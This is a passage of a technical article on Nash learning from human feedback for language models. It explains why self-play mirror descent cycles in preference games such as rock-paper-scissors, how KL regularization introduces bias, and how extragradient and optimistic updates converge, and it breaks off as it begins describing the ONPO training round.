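# Optimistic and Extragradient Updates for Nash Learning from Human Feedback

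## Preference games and why plain self-play can circle the equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. It treats training as a game in which two players each submit a response to the same prompt, and a player scores when people prefer its response. The goal is a model that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent. A natural way to look for such a model is self-play, in which a model trains against its own current version. But in some games, every round of self-play produces a model that beats its predecessor while being further from the goal. The extragradient and optimistic updates correct this by estimating where the game will stand one step later. Both come from the theory of variational inequalities, a branch of optimization that covers both equilibria and ordinary minima.

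### Preference data and cycles

Developers collect preference data by showing a person a prompt and two responses and asking which response is better. People find this easier than scoring a single response on its own. The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model assigns each response y a score r(y), and developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

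A reward model that gives each response a single score can only represent transitive preferences, meaning that if y beats y′ and y′ beats y″, then y must beat y″. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three annotators compare a short answer, a thorough answer and a friendly answer. One ranks them short, thorough, friendly; another ranks them thorough, friendly, short; and the third ranks them friendly, short, thorough. Two of the three prefer short to thorough, two prefer thorough to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. This loop is a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model fails to represent a set of majority preferences if and only if the set contains a Condorcet cycle. It also shows that cycles arise under mild conditions,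 though how often they matter for real prompts is an empirical question.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a training problem for language models. It replaced the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is the policy that does best against its worst-case opponent, arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′). The paper proposed training a language model towards this policy by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's output as the reward.

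One of their examples shows how changing the objective affects the model's responses. Three types of people are almost equally common. The first type prefers y₂ to y₁, the second prefers y₁ to y₃, the third prefers y₃ to y₂, and each type is indifferent between the remaining pairs. If the first type is one percentage point below a third of the population, y₁ has the highest Bradley–Terry reward, so a model that maximizes reward always gives y₁. If the first type is one percentage point above a third, the same model always gives y₂. The solution of the game barely changes. It gives y₁ and y₂ 33.8% of the time each in the first case and 32.8% each in the second, and gives y₃ the rest of the time.

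### The game and its equilibrium

For a fixed prompt with n possible responses, a policy π is a probability distribution over those responses. A language model is a policy because it produces each response with some probability. P(y ≻ y′) denotes the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. These probabilities satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

The preference game is the symmetric two-player game in which each player submits a response and wins with these probabilities. Its payoffs are easiest to handle after subtracting one half, which gives the centred payoff matrix A = P − 1/2. Its entries run from −1/2 to 1/2, and swapping the two responses flips the sign. Three products with this matrix recur throughout the theory:

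- Aπ lists, for each response, its margin over one half against a response drawn from π.
- πᵀAπ′ is the margin by which policy π beats policy π′.
- πᵀAπ is always zero, because any policy draws with itself.

A Nash equilibrium is a policy π\* that wins at least half the time against every other policy, so no response has a positive margin against it. Some papers call it a von Neumann winner, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If π\* gives every response positive probability, it is a full-support equilibrium, and every margin in Aπ\* is zero. The margins average to zero under π\* and none is positive, so none can be negative either.

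The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is twice the amount by which the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write it as 2 max(Aπ), twice the largest entry of Aπ, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Checking single responses is enough because a mixed opponent's margin is an average of the margins of the responses it mixes. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium and never exceeds one.

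The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two policies are: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the policies are identical, and it depends on the order of its arguments. It becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to a response that p often produces.

The algorithms below update logits, real numbers θ(y) that determine the policy through the softmax formula π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)). Whatever values the logits take, the resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The theory mostly assumes a table with one logit per response, although a real language model has far too many possible responses to store such a table.

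### Mirror descent

The plain self-play update is mirror descent, which game theorists also know as multiplicative weights. At each step it chooses the policy π that maximizes

η πᵀAπₜ − KL(π‖πₜ),

where πₜ is the current policy and the step size η > 0 sets how much weight the payoff receives. The payoff term favours responses that beat the current policy, and the KL term keeps the new policy near the old one. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new policy proportional to πₜ(y) exp(η(Aπₜ)(y)). In logits this is simply

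θ ← θ + ηAπ.

Each response's logit rises by η times its margin against the current policy. Both players start from the same policy and face the same payoffs, so one update is enough for both.

Several training methods for language models are versions of this step. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows that exactly minimizing the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), which fits a model directly to comparisons, performs one step of mirror descent. Repeated rounds of IPO therefore follow mirror descent up to sampling error. The behavior of mirror descent in a small game is a fair first guess at how these methods behave, at least when the optimization inside each round is accurate.

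### Game 1: rock-paper-scissors

The first running example has three responses, which may as well be rock, scissors and paper. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock. In that order the centred payoff matrix is

| | rock | scissors | paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| scissors | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| paper | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the uniform policy, which plays each response a third of the time. A policy that always plays rock has the largest possible duality gap, 1, because paper beats it every time.

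If mirror descent starts at 40% rock, 30% scissors and 30% paper, then paper has a margin of 0.05 against this policy, scissors has −0.05 and rock has zero, so the gap is 0.100. One step with η = 0.5 moves the policy to 40.0% rock, 29.3% scissors and 30.8% paper. The new policy beats the old one 50.07% of the time, but it does worse against its strongest opponent, so the gap grows to 0.107. The shift towards paper also improves scissors' margin on the next step. As paper becomes common, scissors will start to win, then rock, then paper again.

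Near the equilibrium one can compute the motion exactly. Let d be the vector of logit displacements from the uniform policy, shifted so that its entries add up to zero. To first order, the softmax formula turns d into a displacement of d/3 in the probabilities, so a step of mirror descent takes d to

d + (η/3)Ad.

Because A changes sign when the responses swap, Ad is perpendicular to d, and in this game its length is √3/2 times that of d. The step therefore moves along the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium, and a straight step along a tangent always ends outside the circle. By Pythagoras, the distance grows by the factor

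√(1 + (η/3)²(3/4)) = √(1 + η²/12).

At η = 0.5, the factor is about 1.0104. The policy completes a lap in about 44 steps, and its distance from equilibrium doubles in about 67. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At η = 0.1, doubling takes about 1,660 steps. The policy stays on its circle only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

This calculation holds only close to the uniform policy, but a short argument covers the rest. Take any preference game with a full-support equilibrium π\* and ask how KL(π\*‖π) changes in one step. The new log-probability of each response is the old one plus η(Aπ)(y), minus the logarithm of the normalizing constant

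Z = Σ π(y) exp(η(Aπ)(y)).

The payoff terms average to zero under π\* because every response ties with π\*, so each step increases the KL divergence by exactly log Z. The exponential function is convex, so Z is at least exp(η πᵀAπ) = exp(0) = 1, and it equals 1 only at an equilibrium. Mirror descent therefore moves the policy away from π\* at every step that doesn't start at an equilibrium, whatever the step size.

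Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, first used a lower bound on this divergence to prove that multiplicative weights moves away from such equilibria. Its policies approach the boundary of the simplex of all policies, where at least one response has probability zero. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, treat log Σ exp(θ(y)) as the energy of the logits and show that its change equals the change in KL divergence from the equilibrium. This energy stays constant in continuous time, and the discrete steps of mirror descent never lower it.

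*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the negative result to almost all zero-sum games, although one of its main theorems assumes a condition that rock-paper-scissors does not meet. The evidence for Game 1 is the earlier proof and the argument above.

Having players sample moves instead of observing exact margins does not fix the update. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that behaviour under sampling concentrates around deterministic strategies, whereas the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is fully mixed. Liu and colleagues found similar problems with preference-training methods in a three-response game. Two of the preferences in the game's cycle hold with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.8, which gives a unique equilibrium of (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), mirror descent diverged. With sampled comparisons,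 repeated IPO and self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which approximates the mirror-descent step, both cycled. A repeated version of direct preference optimization, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time.

### Why not average the policies?

Mirror descent does solve the game in the weaker sense of average-iterate convergence, which means that the average of all the policies during training approaches equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence requires the final policy itself to approach equilibrium. In Game 1, the policies circle the equilibrium, and their average lies near it.

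The logits themselves show why this works in every preference game. Starting from zero, after T steps they equal ηT times Aπ̄, where π̄ is the average policy, so a bound on the largest logit is a bound on the gap of π̄. The energy starts at log n. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that each step adds at most η²/8 to it. No logit can exceed the energy, and it follows that

duality gap of π̄ ≤ 2 log n / (ηT) + η/4.

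With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is √(2 log n / T), the usual 1/√T rate. The energy growth that moves the last policy outward is therefore slow enough that the average policy still approaches equilibrium.

The drawback is that one has to use the average policy. For three responses and a target gap of 0.05, the bound requires about 880 steps, so the average is over about 880 policies. Storing them is trivial when each policy is a table of three numbers, but it takes about 12 terabytes for a language model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call the approach prohibitive because it requires storing every past model and running all of them. Liu and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody has implemented it. A server could reproduce the average policy while running only one model per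 prompt, by drawing a checkpoint at random each time, but it would still have to keep every checkpoint ready.

Averaging the networks' weights would give a single model, but its policy is generally not the average of the networks' policies, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of past weights as an approximation in one of their algorithms. A guarantee about the model that people will actually use requires last-iterate convergence.

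### Game 2: what a penalty does to the equilibrium

The usual way to get it is to change the game. Munos and colleagues charge each player for leaving a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before preference training. In this regularized game the payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref),

where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. (Munos and colleagues write τ for β.) The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also acts as friction. In Game 1 with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the growth factor of mirror descent near equilibrium falls from 1.0104 to about 0.961, so the policy spirals inward.

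The second running example, Game 2, has no preference cycle. It has two responses, a and b, and people prefer a to b 60% of the time, so the equilibrium is always to play a. If a policy plays a with probability p, its strongest opponent is the policy that always plays a, and the duality gap is 0.2(1 − p). Plain mirror descent converges to this equilibrium. It raises the logit of a relative to that of b by 0.1η at every step, and from a uniform start with η = 0.5 it plays a more than 99% of the time after 92 steps.

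Now add the penalty. At the regularized equilibrium each player's policy is the best response to itself, and Zhou and colleagues write this condition in logits. In the present notation it reads

θ = θ_ref + Aπ/β,

up to a constant added to every logit. In Game 2 the margin of a exceeds that of b by 0.1 against any policy. With a uniform reference, the logit of a is therefore 0.1/β above that of b, and p = σ(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 this is σ(1), or 73%. The regularized equilibrium gives the worse response more than a quarter of the time. Against the policy that always plays a it wins only 47.3% of comparisons, a shortfall of 2.7 points, and its duality gap is about 0.054.

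That number is the regularization bias: the duality gap, in the original game, of the regularized game's equilibrium. No amount of training on the regularized game removes it, because it belongs to the point that training approaches. It does fall as β falls:

| β | Probability of a | Regularization bias | General bound, 2β log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.076 | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.054 | 0.139 |
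| 0.05 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.0013 | 0.028 |

The last column uses a bound by Zhou and colleagues, who proved that the bias is at most 2β log n in any preference game with n responses and a uniform reference. No policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy exceeds log n, so the penalties can distort the gap by at most 2β log n. The bound is loose in Game 2, but it confirms that shrinking β can make the bias arbitrarily small, although convergence is slower.

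These figures assume a uniform reference model, and they get worse if the reference rarely gives response a. If it gives a only 1% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the penalty keeps a at 2.7% in the regularized equilibrium, and the bias is 0.195, close to the worst value possible in this game. Getting a above 90% would require β below about 0.015. Such a reference is not unusual, since developers use preference training partly to bring out responses that the starting model seldom gives.

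Chen and colleagues call the bias of regularized methods "unavoidable", and the fixed-point condition shows when this holds. If the reference gives every response positive probability, so does the regularized equilibrium. If that policy were also an equilibrium of the original game, all its margins would be zero, the term Aπ/β would vanish, and the policy would equal the reference. The bias is therefore zero only when the reference already solves the original game. Game 1 with a uniform reference meets this condition, so Game 1 alone would understate the bias that the penalty can cause. In the three-response game of Liu and colleagues, a mirror-descent method for the regularized game converged, but to a point other than (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

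Whether the bias is a defect depends on the purpose of the penalty. Munos and colleagues introduced it partly because a preference model is more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and partly for cases where the model should stay near a policy known to be safe. A developer who distrusts the preference model far from the reference may prefer the regularized equilibrium to the original one. But the same β also stops the spiral, so a developer who needs it for that purpose has to accept the bias even without a reason to stay near the reference. An update that spiralled inward without the penalty would let the developer choose β only by how close the policy should stay to the reference. The question is whether the policy at the end of training can approach the equilibrium of the original game without this bias.

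## What the extragradient step does

Mirror descent spirals outward in Game 1 because each step uses the margins at its starting point, which point along a tangent to the circle around the equilibrium. Seen from that starting point, the margins a little further round the circle also point partly inward. A step that used the margins at its own end point would therefore approach the equilibrium without any penalty. The end point is unknown until the step is over, so the extragradient method estimates it with a trial step.

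### The preference game as a variational inequality

A variational inequality consists of a convex set Z of allowed points and an operator F, which assigns a vector to each point. A solution is a point z\* in Z that satisfies

⟨F(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z,

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If F is the gradient of a function, this condition means that no allowed direction leads downhill from z\* to first order, as at an ordinary minimum. The equilibrium conditions of a two-player game take the same form. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this fact to bring methods for variational inequalities to image generators that learn by competing against a classifier.

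In the preference game, Z is the set of all policies and F(π) = −Aπ, with a minus sign because the theory is written for minimization. The condition becomes πᵀAπ\* ≤ π\*ᵀAπ\* = 0 for every policy π. No policy has a positive margin against π\*, so the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The convergence theory requires F to be monotone, meaning that

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′ in Z.

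The gradient of a convex function has this property because the function's slope never decreases as one moves in a fixed direction. In the preference game, the left-hand side is −(π − π′)ᵀA(π − π′). The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses flips the sign of every entry, so the terms cancel in pairs and the expression is always zero. The game is therefore monotone, but not strictly. The penalty from the regularized game would add β(KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)), which is positive whenever the two policies differ. This added term makes mirror descent spiral inward in the regularized game.

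Skew symmetry also explains why Game 1 has no hidden objective that training could improve. Suppose some function had Aπ as its gradient. Moving gradually from always playing scissors to always playing rock would raise that function by 1/2, the margin of rock over scissors. Moving from rock to paper would add another 1/2, and so would moving from paper back to scissors. The function would then be 3/2 higher at the same policy, which is impossible. Game 2 has only two responses, so it has no such loop. It does have an objective, 0.1p, where p is the probability of response a, and plain mirror descent increases it without trouble.

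The theory also assumes that F is Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. No entry of A exceeds 1/2 in size, so the margins change by at most half the total absolute change in the probabilities, regardless of the number of responses.

### The proximal point method

The proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970, uses the margins at the end of the step. In logits, with π⁺ as the policy that belongs to θ⁺, it reads

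θ⁺ = θ + ηAπ⁺.

This step is implicit because π⁺ appears on both sides. It has the same form as the equilibrium condition of the regularized game, θ = θ_ref + Aπ/β, so one proximal step exactly solves a regularized game with the current policy as the reference and β = 1/η.

The update converges because each step brings the policy closer to the equilibrium π\*. Averaging log(π⁺/π) = ηAπ⁺ − log Z under π⁺ gives KL(π⁺‖π) on the left. The payoff term on the right vanishes because any policy draws with itself, so log Z = −KL(π⁺‖π). In mirror descent, the divergence from a full-support equilibrium grew by log Z, which was never negative. Since log Z now equals −KL(π⁺‖π), that divergence falls by exactly KL(π⁺‖π) at each step, however large η is. If the equilibrium leaves out some responses, the divergence falls by at least that much.

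In Game 1, this is visible in the geometry. A proximal step starts on the tangent to the circle around the equilibrium that passes through its destination, so it starts outside that circle. Near the equilibrium, let ω be the ratio of a plain step's length to the current distance from the equilibrium, so that ω² = η²/12. A plain step multiplies that distance by √(1 + ω²), and a proximal step divides it by the same number.

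The drawback is the computation needed to solve for π⁺. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) treats the proximal point method mainly as a benchmark that other methods approximate with less computation.

### Extragradient and Mirror Prox

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. Gidel and colleagues trace the idea further back, to work by Polyak in 1963 on extrapolated prices that stabilize a market. The method replaces the unknown destination with the result of an ordinary step:

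θ½ = θ + ηAπ

θ⁺ = θ + ηAπ½

The first line is a mirror-descent step used only to produce the trial policy π½. The second line starts again from the original logits θ and applies the margins measured against π½. Each update requires two payoff gradients, Aπ and Aπ½.

Korpelevich's version updates the points directly and, after each line, projects the result onto the nearest allowed point. Nemirovski generalized it to other notions of distance in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* (2004). His method, Mirror Prox, gives the two lines above when the distance is the KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues obtain the same lines, with extra terms for the penalty, by using the game's symmetry to simplify a two-player algorithm. They reject the projected version for language models because projecting a neural network's output probabilities is intractable. Tiapkin,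 Calandriello and colleagues offer another reading of the second line in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (2025), describing the trial policy as an improved opponent for the current one.

From the starting policy in Game 1 (40% rock, 30% scissors and 30% paper) with η = 0.5, the trial step leads to 39.99% rock, 29.25% scissors and 30.75% paper. Against this trial policy, rock no longer breaks even but has a margin of −0.0075, because paper is now more common than scissors. The real step therefore lowers rock's probability and ends at 39.86% rock, 29.32% scissors and 30.82% paper. The KL divergence from the uniform policy starts at 0.00947. The two end points are almost the same, but a plain step would raise the divergence to 0.00965, while the extragradient step lowers it to 0.00928.

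The duality gap nevertheless rises on this step, from 0.100 to 0.105. The gap depends on the direction from the equilibrium as well as the distance, and here the rotation raises the gap more than the small reduction in distance lowers it. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) also reports that the gap can rise temporarily under extragradient. A developer who monitored only the gap over a few steps could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

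The divergence falls in every preference game, provided that η is below 2. For the extragradient step,

log Z = η(π⁺ − π½)ᵀA(π½ − π) − KL(π⁺‖π½) − KL(π½‖π).

The first term is the error from measuring the margins at the trial policy instead of the true destination. By the bound of 1/2 on the entries of A and a standard inequality due to Pinsker, this error is at most η/2 times the sum of the two divergences. It follows that

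log Z ≤ −(1 − η/2)(KL(π⁺‖π½) + KL(π½‖π)).

The right-hand side is negative unless the policy has stopped moving. With a full-support equilibrium, the divergence also keeps every probability away from zero, and the policy converges to an equilibrium. Korpelevich's original proof rests on the same kind of inequality for ordinary distance, which Cai and colleagues restate as

‖z⁺ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖z − z½‖².

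### How fast Game 1 converges

Let d again be the displacement of the logits from the uniform policy, and write J for (η/3)A. Near the equilibrium, Jd is perpendicular to d and ω times as long, and applying J twice gives −ω²d. The trial point is d + Jd, so the extragradient step leads to

d + J(d + Jd) = (1 − ω²)d + Jd.

By Pythagoras, the squared distance changes by the factor (1 − ω²)² + ω², so the distance itself changes by

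√(1 − ω² + ω⁴).

Gidel and colleagues derive the same expression for the game in which one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it, with η in place of ω.

At η = 0.5 this factor is 0.98975, while the proximal point factor is 0.98974. The policy still circles the equilibrium about once every 43 steps, but each lap brings it about 36% closer. Reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 447 steps, or 894 gradient evaluations.

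The inward movement is proportional to the square of the step size. The table gives the factor by which one step, taken near the equilibrium, multiplies the distance to it.

| η | Plain step | Extragradient | Proximal point | Extragradient steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | about 11,060 |
| 0.5 | 1.0104 | 0.9897 | 0.9897 | 447 |
| 1 | 1.041 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 116 |
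| 2 | 1.155 | 0.882 | 0.866 | 37 |
| 4 | 1.528 | 1.202 | 0.655 | never |

Small step sizes slow the method, which needs about 300 times as many steps at η = 0.1 as at η = 2. But the trial step estimates the destination well only when it is short, and in this game extragradient diverges near the equilibrium once η exceeds √12 (about 3.46). The proximal point method has no such limit on η.

Mokhtari and colleagues explain both results by expanding the proximal step in powers of η. In the present notation, a proximal step multiplies d by 1 + J + J² + J³ + ⋯. A plain step keeps the first two terms, and extragradient keeps three. The J² term produces the inward movement needed for convergence, and the plain step omits it. Adding J³ would require a third gradient, or 50% more work, and at η = 0.5 would only improve the factor from 0.98975 to 0.98931.

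### General rates

The extragradient method converges linearly on Game 1, but convergence is only guaranteed at a slower rate across all monotone Lipschitz problems. That rate depends on whether one averages the iterates or keeps only the last.

For the average, Nemirovski proved an error of order 1/T after T steps, against the 1/√T of plain mirror descent. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) recovers this rate for the Euclidean version by treating it as an approximate proximal point method. In the preference game the bound follows from the inequality for log Z. Starting from the uniform policy, with η at most 2, the average of the trial policies satisfies

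duality gap ≤ 2 log n / (ηT).

The corresponding bound for mirror descent had an extra term of η/4, so η had to shrink as the target gap shrank. Without that term, η can stay at 2. For three responses and a target gap of 0.05, the bound falls from about 880 steps to 22, or 44 gradient evaluations. Averaging 22 models is easier than averaging 880, but the saving depends on n being small. If responses are 500 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, log n is about 5,760 and the same bound gives about 115,000 steps.

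The last point converges more slowly than the average in the worst case. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that its error is of order 1/√T for unconstrained problems, assuming that the derivative of F is also Lipschitz. They also proved that no better rate is possible for a broad class of methods that apply the same rule at every step, which includes extragradient with a constant step size. A decaying step size does not help extragradient either.

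Policies are constrained because their probabilities must be non-negative and sum to one. Cai and colleagues extended the 1/√T rate to any closed convex set, with a constant step size below 1/L and no assumption about the derivative of F. Korpelevich's inequality bounds the sum of the squared trial steps, so after T steps at least one of them has length at most of order 1/√T. This shows that some point along the way is good, but not necessarily the last one. To prove the rate for the last point, they needed a measure of error that never rises from one step to the next. The duality gap and several other standard measures can rise, so they used the tangent residual, which is the length of F after removing the part that the boundary of the set blocks. Using a computer search, they first proved that the tangent residual never rises through a polynomial identity in 27 variables, and they later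 simplified the proof.

The slow rate doesn't contradict the linear convergence of Game 1. For each T, Golowich and colleagues choose a different game, whose rotation is so weak that T steps are too few to converge. A developer can face a similar problem when using one step size for many prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt form the cycle of Game 1, and the answers to another form the same cycle but with each preference holding only 55% of the time. At η = 2, the first cycle needs 37 steps for a hundredfold reduction and the second needs about 2,770. The weaker cycle is less harmful, though, because no policy's duality gap there can exceed 0.1, and a bound on the gap takes this into account.

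Some methods are faster than extragradient in this general setting. Cai and colleagues list algorithms whose last point reaches an error of order 1/T, measured by the size of F, and recommend them to anyone who only wants to solve the problem. They themselves are interested in how simple learning rules behave in games.

Neither last-iterate theorem covers the update in logits, because both use ordinary distance. Orabona (2026) explains why the proofs don't carry over in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. When a method based on ordinary distance slows down, it must be near a solution. A multiplicative update can also slow down when a response's probability is close to zero, because multiplying a tiny number changes it very little. The inequality for log Z rules this out when the equilibrium has full support, but it gives no convergence rate, and equilibria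 that omit some responses need a separate argument.

### Updates that resemble extragradient

Extragradient works because it measures the margins ahead of the policy's current position, whereas several familiar updates measure them too late. One such update trains against an older opponent, such as a checkpoint that developers refresh only occasionally, so the margins lag behind the policy. If the opponent in Game 1 is always one step old, the distance grows by about 2.8% per step at η = 0.5, compared with 1.0% when the opponent is the current policy.

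Momentum adds a fraction of the previous displacement to each step. This speeds up many minimization problems, where successive steps point in similar directions. On a circle, the previous displacement points along an old tangent, which leads outward. With a momentum coefficient of 0.5, the growth in Game 1 rises to about 8% per step. Gidel and colleagues report that Nesterov's version also fails to converge on their test game. It resembles extragradient in computing an intermediate point, but it doesn't measure the gradient there and then return to the start.

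When two separate players take turns, so that the second responds to the first player's new move, they no longer spiral outward. They stay within a bounded region, but they keep circling and never reach the equilibrium.

The closest lookalike is simply two ordinary steps in a row, which also use two gradients, measured at exactly the same two policies. In Game 1 they lead to

d + 2Jd + J²d = (1 − ω²)d + 2Jd.

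The inward part, −ω²d, is the same as for extragradient, but the sideways part is twice as long. The distance therefore changes by the factor

√((1 − ω²)² + 4ω²) = 1 + ω²,

which is 1.021 at η = 0.5. Halving the step size so that the two steps together cover the usual distance only reduces the factor to 1.005. Extragradient converges because it goes back to the starting point before applying the second gradient, which removes one of the two sideways movements.

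The LookAhead method takes k ordinary steps and then returns part of the way, stopping at a fraction α of the distance from the starting point to where the steps led. Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* that it converges if α is below 1 − 1/k and the step size is small enough. With k = 2, α = 1/4 and η = 0.5, each round shrinks the distance in Game 1 by about 0.26%, while extragradient shrinks it by 1.03% using the same two gradients.

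Extragradient computes one gradient that never enters the final update directly, which Gidel and colleagues call wasted. When each gradient requires generating and comparing responses, this extra gradient doubles the computation per step. Optimistic updates therefore replace it with a gradient from the previous step.

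## Optimistic updates reuse the previous gradient

Like extragradient, the optimistic update first moves to a trial policy, but it uses the gradient from the previous step to get there. Each step therefore needs only one new gradient, computed at the trial policy. The old gradient is slightly out of date, but it is usually a good substitute because the policy moves little between steps when the step size is small.

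### The update in two lines and in one

Let θ(t) be the logits at the start of step t, π̂(t) the trial policy, θ̂(t) its logits, and g(t) = Aπ̂(t) the margins against it. The optimistic update is

θ̂(t) = θ(t) + ηg(t−1)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηg(t).

Only the first line differs from extragradient, which would use Aπ(t), the margins against the current policy. The first step has no stored gradient, so g(0) is zero and the first trial policy is the starting policy.

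Popov's *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points* (1980) introduced the optimistic update for ordinary distance. As Orabona recounts, Popov proved that it converges with any fixed step size below 1/(3L), but the result was not widely known and later researchers published weaker ones. Rakhlin and Sridharan's *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) studied a more general form in online learning, where a learner chooses a policy before seeing its payoffs. Their learner can use any prediction of the coming gradient in the first line. Predicting Aπ(t) gives Mirror Prox, and predicting g(t−1) gives the optimistic update, which is called optimistic because the learner trusts the prediction. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015), by Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, also analysed predictions that average the last H gradients,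 but the bound for these is H times larger.

The trial policies also follow a rule of their own. The next trial logits are θ(t+1) + ηg(t), which equals θ(t) + 2ηg(t). Since θ(t) = θ̂(t) − ηg(t−1), it follows that

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + η(2g(t) − g(t−1)).

The two forms are equivalent because steps in logits add up. With Euclidean distance, the updates use projections, which don't add up this way, so the one-line form is a different method from Popov's.

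The combination 2g(t) − g(t−1) adds the gradient's latest change to the latest gradient. The result is a straight-line forecast of g(t+1), the gradient that the proximal point method would use. Reusing the old gradient helps because it gives the old margins a negative weight, which makes the policy react early. Training against an old opponent instead gives that opponent's margins a positive weight, so the policy reacts late and the spiral in Game 1 gets worse.

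In Game 1, from 40% rock, 30% scissors and 30% paper with η = 0.5, the first step is a plain one. The second step uses the forecast:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins at the start | 0 | −0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Margins after the plain step | −0.0075 | −0.0462 | 0.0537 |
| Forecast for the next policy | −0.0150 | −0.0424 | 0.0574 |
| True margins at the next policy | −0.0150 | −0.0402 | 0.0553 |

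The step with the forecast lowers the KL divergence from the uniform policy from 0.00965 to 0.00948.

### One gradient per step in Game 1

Near the equilibrium, with J = (η/3)A as before, the displacement of the trial policy's logits follows

d(t+1) = d(t) + 2Jd(t) − Jd(t−1).

Since J turns a displacement by a right angle and scales it by ω = η/√12, one can treat displacements as complex numbers and J as multiplication by iω. A displacement that turns and shrinks equally at every step gets multiplied by a fixed number λ, which must satisfy

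λ² = (1 + 2iω)λ − iω.

The solutions are λ = (1 + 2iω ± √(1 − 4ω²))/2. The smaller one dies out within a few steps, and the larger one sets the long-run speed. As long as ω is at most 1/2, the squared distance shrinks at each step by the factor

(1 + √(1 − 4ω²))/2.

At η = 0.5, the distance itself shrinks by a factor of 0.98930 per step, slightly better than extragradient's 0.98975. A hundredfold reduction takes about 428 steps. Each step needs one gradient evaluation, so the total is also about 428, compared with 894 for extragradient.

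| η | Optimistic factor per step | Gradients for a hundredfold reduction, optimistic | The same, extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | about 11,040 | about 22,120 |
| 0.5 | 0.9893 | 428 | 894 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 96 | 232 |
| 1.5 | 0.866 | 32 | 112 |
| 2 | 1 | never | 74 |

The drawback is that the optimistic update converges over a narrower range of step sizes. In this game it stops converging at η = 2, whereas extragradient converges at step sizes up to about 3.46. But the wider range doesn't make up for computing a second gradient at each step. At its best step size for Game 1, about 2.45, extragradient needs 64 gradients, twice as many as the optimistic update at η = 1.5.

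### Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns the update into a training method for language models, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). ONPO cannot store g(t−1) as a table of margins, so it keeps a second model, the auxiliary policy μ(t), which corresponds to θ(t). The policy that generates responses, π(t), corresponds to the trial policy. Both start as copies of a model already fine-tuned on example responses.

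Each round has three steps:

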